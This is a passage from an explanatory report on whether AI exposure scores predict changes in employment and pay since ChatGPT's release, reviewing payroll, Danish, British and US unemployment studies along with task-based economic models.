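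Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same two effects after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries and measured exposure with the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Postings in highly exposed occupations fell by an average of 6.1 percent.

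The change in pay depended on which tasks were exposed to AI. Pay rose if AI could do the less skilled parts of a job. For instance, a human resources specialist who no longer does paperwork can concentrate on difficult staff problems. Pay fell if AI could do the more demanding parts, as for junior software engineers. Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that they compared jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, so an ordinary exposure score would not have shown the difference.

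Klein Teeselink called this "early evidence", and the effect seems to be small. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes "slightly higher wages" over two and a half years in jobs where the lower-skill tasks were exposed. For jobs where the higher-skill tasks were exposed, King's College London reports that pay fell, while Lund and colleagues describe it as stagnating.

The employment results are harder to reconcile with Autor and Thompson's model. Lund and colleagues report that only automation of the more expert tasks predicted job losses, whereas in the model those jobs should attract more workers. Timing may explain part of the conflict. A firm can stop advertising jobs within weeks, but less qualified people may take years to move into a newly accessible occupation. Job postings also measure hiring plans, not the number of people employed. Klein Teeselink, discussing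 his separate research on Britain, suggested that firms might be hiring less because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years.

Demand could also explain it, because Autor and Thompson assume that customers respond strongly to lower prices in every occupation. Klein Teeselink said economists know little about which occupations this is true for.

Postings fell more in countries with strict employment protection and less in those with good digital infrastructure. King's College London presents these differences as findings, but Lund and colleagues note that 39 countries are too few to give much confidence in them.

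### Chains of tasks and weak links

Exposure scores treat each task separately. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, instead models production as a sequence of steps. As Lund and colleagues summarize it, AI carries out runs of adjacent steps, and firms combine the remaining steps into new jobs. The order of the steps therefore affects how much of a job AI takes over.

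Suppose a job has six steps of 20 minutes each, and AI can do three of them. The exposure score is 50 percent whichever three they are. Each time the worker hands work to AI, giving instructions and checking the result takes 10 minutes. If the three steps are adjacent, the worker hands over once and saves 60 − 10 = 50 minutes. If AI can do every other step, the worker hands over three times and saves 60 − 30 = 30 minutes. If each handover took 20 minutes, handing over the alternating steps would save nothing, but handing over the adjacent ones would still save 40 minutes.

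The creation of new jobs is also a problem for the expertise model, which assumes that workers keep all the tasks machines don't do. If software takes over an accounting clerk's easy tasks, the firm might give the hard ones to its accountants and eliminate the clerk's position, so the clerk never gets the higher pay the model predicts. Autor and Thompson argue that tasks stay together because splitting them is inconvenient, but they don't model this. AI could make some tasks easier to transfer between workers.

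The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb consider jobs in which one badly done task spoils the rest. They use an O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In such a model, the value of the work depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together.

Suppose a worker does four tasks, each at a quality of 0.8 out of 1, and the value of the result is the four qualities multiplied together, or 0.8⁴ = 0.41. A machine takes over one task at the same quality, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other three to 0.9. The result is now worth 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58, which is 42 percent more. If the machine's quality were only 0.5, the result would be worth 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.36, which is less than before, so the firm should leave the task to the worker.

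When such a job has a score of 75 percent, the remaining task may become more valuable because everything else depends on it, so the worker doesn't necessarily lose three quarters of the work's value. But the worker's position can change abruptly if a machine becomes able to do that task too. A score that adds up tasks one by one greatly understates this change, because it would rise only from 75 to 100 percent.

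### New kinds of work

Task lists also grow. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller traced new job titles in the US census's index of occupations from 1940 to 2018. They found most people now work in job specialties introduced since 1940, which even a perfectly accurate exposure score for the jobs of 1940 would not have covered.

Autor and Thompson checked their task data against these job titles. Occupations that added more tasks between 1977 and 2018 also gained more new titles, even though the two measures come from unrelated sources. An extra 1 percent of new tasks was associated with about 4.5 percent more new titles.

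New work also tends to pay more than existing work. In a 2026 follow-up, the same four economists attribute the difference to scarce expertise, because few people can do a new job yet. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the follow-up, *What makes new work different from more work?*, gives the example of factories built during the Second World War, which seem to have helped local workers move into better-paid work that needed more expertise.

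An exposure score therefore estimates how much of a job's current work could be automated, but not how much new work might replace it. If AI automates five of a job's ten tasks and the job gains four new ones, the worker has nine tasks, not five. But workers may not keep the new tasks. GPT-4.1 labeled 77 percent of the tasks that occupations added between 1977 and 2018 as abstract, compared with 33 percent of those that existed in 1977. Language models are better at much of this abstract work than earlier computers were, so they might take over new tasks sooner.

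### When AI does hard and easy tasks alike

The expertise model is most useful when machines take mainly the hard tasks or mainly the easy ones. In the earlier example, the accounting clerk's tasks were at levels 5, 7, 7 and 9. If AI takes the easiest and the hardest, the average stays at 7, so Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise would not change. But the hardest remaining task is at level 7 instead of 9, so 30 percent of workers qualify for the job instead of 10 percent.

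The measure doesn't capture this because it averages an occupation's tasks, whereas in the model only the hardest task determines who can enter. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that they use the average in place of the hardest task. This matters more for AI that can prove theorems as well as draft routine emails than for the computers of the 1980s, which mostly followed explicit rules.

AI can also lower the expertise a task requires without taking the task away from people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 marketers and grant writers worked with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers gained the most. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find the same pattern in many experiments on simple tasks, but mixed results on complex ones.

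If weaker writers can produce good grant applications, more people can compete for the job and pay may fall, as the model predicts when a job requires less expertise. But the job's task list would still include writing, described in the same words, so a measure based on which tasks an occupation gains and loses would show no change.

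## Exposure scores tested against jobs and pay since 2022

Economists now have more than three years of data on occupations with high exposure scores since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Young Americans in those occupations have fallen behind in employment, mainly because firms hire fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to this. They have found much smaller changes in pay.

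### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Most of the studies use a design called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how employment changed after November 2022 in highly exposed occupations and in less exposed ones, then subtract one change from the other. If the number of loan clerks falls by 5 percent while the number of nursing aides grows by 4 percent, the difference is 9 percentage points.

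That gap equals AI's effect only if the number of loan clerks would also have grown by 4 percent without AI. If higher interest rates would have reduced lending and cut the number of clerks by 2 percent anyway, AI accounts for only 3 of the 9 points. The comparison is also valid only if AI didn't affect the number of aides. If AI leads people who would have become clerks to become aides instead, the number of aides grows and the gap overstates the loss of clerks' jobs.

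Several other things changed at about the same time. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology firms slowed their hiring after the pandemic boom. Remote work may make firms less willing to hire beginners, and it is most common in the office jobs that score high for exposure. The pandemic had also disrupted young people's education.

Researchers usually check whether more exposed and less exposed occupations followed similar trends before ChatGPT, and often the trends differed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that exposed jobs were already declining.

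### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's β scores from 2023, which give half credit to tasks that need extra software.

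They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

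The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, as did other workers.

Earlier versions of the study emphasized a 13 percent decline from a regression that compared exposure groups within the same firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasize the simpler comparison. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but they are imprecise in some samples and changed more than the other results when the researchers improved their data. A 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave 13 percent as the fall in junior hiring at companies that adopted AI. If the figure came from the payroll study, that description is wrong, because ADP's records are anonymous and can't show which firms adopted AI.

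### Can something else explain the shortfall?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while controlling for other occupational features. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the two groups for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms observed since 2018.

| Controlling for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
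|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a reply to critics, found that interest rates make almost no difference to the decline. It also argued that they are a poor explanation for a decline concentrated among beginners. But its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

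Controlling for the share of graduates has a much larger effect. It halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap is no longer statistically significant. If graduates have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, though exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that employ few graduates.

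The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 came later and are hard to explain as a return to normal, but they could reflect a slower change that began before ChatGPT and continued after its release.

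A general hiring freeze is harder to rule out. A freeze affects people entering the labor market more than those who already have jobs, and exposed occupations rely more on people who start work at 22 or later because many require a degree. This could produce the age pattern without AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, where the later starting age should matter less.

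Their best evidence for AI's involvement uses Anthropic's records of whether people delegate tasks to Claude or work through them with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where delegation was one standard deviation more common. The gap was under 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and smaller for older workers. Working through tasks with Claude had no such association among the young. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, but the records cover only people who use Claude.

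### A smaller gap in the national survey

The 19 percent figure probably doesn't apply to the whole country, because ADP's payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, with a range of uncertainty that included zero.

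The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in the two sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payrolls. But in education, health and public administration, exposed occupations grew much faster than unexposed ones in the survey and slightly slower in the payrolls. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses accounts for some of the difference, but even the unweighted survey gives a gap of only 4.7 points. Some young people may also have found exposed jobs at small or new firms that aren't in the ADP sample.

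### Danish firms with and without AI

An exposure score can't show whether a firm that stopped hiring had started using AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared Danish workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that hadn't, within 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They used the 2023 scores only to help choose these occupations. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

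The study found the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, even those that also provided their own chatbot and training. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest differences in hiring, departures or total employment between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

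This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI is behind the decline, at least in Denmark up to the end of 2024. It isn't conclusive, partly because workers at the other workplaces used AI too. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 93 percent where the employer did everything to promote them. Firms may also put off hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken their customers. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects.

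del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had contrasted falling demand for young workers in the United States with negligible effects in Denmark. The newer Danish results make the two countries look more alike. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cause, because the Danish study separates firms by whether they adopted AI and the American one can't. The closest American substitute is a comparison of states. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest Claude use, and by the least in the states with the lowest. But states that use Claude heavily may differ in many other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

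Danish jobs changed in other ways. Between 8 and 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. The share was 17 percent at workplaces that promoted chatbots. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation.

### Unemployment and hiring among workers of all ages

Ahn and Carollo's *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026) covers workers of all ages in the Current Population Survey and groups occupations by the same GPT-4 scores that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used.

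| Exposure score | Share of labor force | Average unemployment, 2012–2026 | Rise in unemployment since the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 34% | 7.6% | 0.4 points |
| 25–50% | 43% | 3.4% | 0.4 points |
| 50–75% | 19% | 3.9% | 0.6 points |
| 75% or more | 4% | 3.7% | 1.4 points |

Unemployment rose most in the most exposed group, which includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers. It rose mainly because unemployed people in this group took longer to find work, and only slightly because more people lost their jobs. This matches the payroll data. The difference between groups depends partly on how the researchers treat unemployed people with no recorded occupation, many of whom have never worked. Assigning these people a score based on similar workers raises the increase in the least exposed group from 0.4 points to 0.9.

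Ahn and Carollo also estimated each industry's AI use from the share of its job advertisements that mention AI skills. Among exposed workers, the chances of finding a job fell more for those in industries that use more AI. Since 2025, people in the most exposed occupations have also become more likely to report new duties with the same employer, as in Denmark.

By contrast, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no detectable increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, according to the digital agency Digital Applied (2026). Their result may differ because their score counts only tasks for which people already use Claude. The size of the groups may matter too. Together, Ahn and Carollo's two most exposed groups make up 23 percent of the labor force, and their unemployment rose by about 0.7 points, only 0.3 points more than everyone else's. A difference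 that small would be easy to miss in a survey.

Other estimates are far larger. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Dominski and Lee in which employment fell 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points more over about two years in occupations with 10 points more exposure. This result is hard to reconcile with the payroll data, in which the most exposed fifth of occupations kept growing.

### British job advertisements and remote work

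Job advertisements can show a change in hiring before employment figures do. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models score the tasks that British workers report doing, then compared advertisements for more and less exposed occupations. After 2022, new advertisements fell by about 8 percent more for every 30-percentile-point increase in exposure. A decline appeared whichever model's scores were used.

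The result disappeared when the researchers allowed advertisements for remote-friendly jobs to follow their own path over time. They then found a significant increase in advertisements for exposed occupations with seven models' scores and a small decrease with two, and the average was indistinguishable from zero. Exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82 across British occupations, so too few jobs are high on one and low on the other to separate their effects. In the American payroll data, by contrast, controlling for remote work barely reduced the gap for young workers.

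An earlier version of the British research, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, estimated that vacancies were 5.5 percent below expectation and that the pay premium for exposed work had fallen by nearly 12 percent. The revised version no longer emphasizes either number and does not attribute either trend to AI.

### Firms that grow while automating tasks

Even if AI takes over tasks, employment in exposed occupations may hold up because the firms that use AI grow. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, 2025) measured both effects in American firms from 2010 to 2023. They identified each firm's uses of AI from the résumés of AI specialists, then matched those uses to O\*NET tasks with similar descriptions.

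They found that employment was related to how exposure is spread across a job's tasks, as well as to its average. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of the work in each of one employee's ten tasks, and all of the work in three of another employee's ten tasks. Average exposure is 30 percent for both, but the second employee can drop three tasks and focus on the other seven. Over five years, an occupation's share of a firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent for each standard-deviation increase in average exposure, and rose by about 7.5 percent for each standard-deviation increase in the concentration of exposure in a few tasks. The exposure scores used in the studies of ChatGPT measure only the average.

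Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so Hampole and colleagues predicted adoption from the universities where each firm had usually recruited. A firm could adopt AI more cheaply when those universities began to produce more AI graduates, regardless of its own prospects. Firms that adopted AI for this reason increased their revenue and employment. Within firms, highly paid and exposed jobs shrank by about 3 percent relative to the least exposed ones, but across the economy, the growth of AI-using firms slightly more than offset this.

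The data mostly predate generative AI, so they can't explain what has happened to young workers since 2022. But they suggest why total employment in exposed occupations could hold up while AI takes over some of their tasks.

### Pay has changed less than employment

In the payroll data, base pay changed in much the same way in exposed and unexposed occupations, including for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects in Autor and Thompson's model may be canceling each other out, with pay rising where AI automates easy tasks and falling where it automates hard ones. Pay may also be slow to adjust. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs, so they could have missed some of the change in pay.

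In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on chatbot users' earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the limit at 1 percent and reported that chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time. With savings that small, employers would have had to pass most of the benefit on to workers to raise pay by even 2 percent. The null result is therefore unsurprising given how people used chatbots in 2024, and it is only weak evidence of what would happen if AI saved much more time.

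Ahn and Carollo did find that pay in more exposed occupations in the United States, though still growing faster than in others, has had a smaller lead since 2023. The difference in annual pay growth between occupations one standard deviation apart in exposure fell from about 0.8 percentage points to about 0.4.

British pay has moved in the same direction. Henseke and colleagues compared occupations about 50 percentile points apart in exposure and found the pay gap between them was around 2 percent smaller in 2023 to early 2026 than in 2022. The result was nearly the same with all nine models' scores. But the gap had already narrowed by about 3 percent between 2017 and 2021. It then held steady until 2023 and began to shrink again in 2024. That timing matches the spread of AI at work better than it matches the release of ChatGPT, though the earlier trend may also have resumed.

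*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that weekly earnings in the United States rose by about $95 more in occupations with above-median exposure than in other occupations, while unemployment rose by 1.2 points more. The study concludes that AI probably didn't cause either difference, because the two groups were already following different trends. A gap in dollars can also widen without any change in relative pay. If a job paying $1,500 a week and one paying $700 both get a 12 percent raise, the gap between them grows by $96.

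The fall in young workers' employment is better established than any effect on pay. It is large in American payroll data, also appears in Denmark, and has continued to grow. The pay estimates are small and differ in direction. However, researchers have not established what caused the fall in employment, and the Danish results are a good reason to doubt that AI explains all of it.

### Does the choice of score matter?

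When the effect is small, the choice of score can determine the result. The clearest case is the county-level estimate by Yin and colleagues, which changed sign depending on which language model did the scoring. In their data on individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. The British models' estimates of the share of jobs that are highly exposed varied even more, from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, but the models ranked jobs similarly, so Henseke and colleagues used only the rankings in their tests.

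The result for young Americans depends less on which score is used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five others, including the older one by Felten, Raj and Seamans and Microsoft's measure of Copilot use. Employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent with each of them, so the finding is unlikely to be an accident of GPT-4's labels. But most of these scores rate cognitive office work as highly exposed, so something else that affected such work could still be the cause.

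### Combining scores to predict unemployment

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) used unemployment insurance records from every US state for 2010 to 2020 to test whether exposure scores identify the occupations where people become unemployed. No single score predicted unemployment or job separations well, but a weighted combination did. Lund and colleagues report that the combination explained 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk. It also added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region could explain.

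Combining exposure scores can perform much better than using any one of them alone if each score covers a different technology. In the invented example below, one score measures exposure to robots and the other measures exposure to software that handles text.

| Occupation | Robot score | Text score | Sum | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse packer | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9% |
| Data entry clerk | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9% |
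| Plumber | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Therapist | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5% |

The sum of the two scores explains all of the variation in unemployment, while each score alone explains only about 10 percent because it omits workers exposed to the other technology.

Part of the improvement may come from the weights, which the researchers chose to favor the most informative scores. Adding scores to a regression also never makes it fit the same data worse. The records end two years before ChatGPT's release, so language models can't have caused the unemployment that the combined score predicted. Its success must partly reflect other technologies, or other reasons why people in those occupations lose their jobs.
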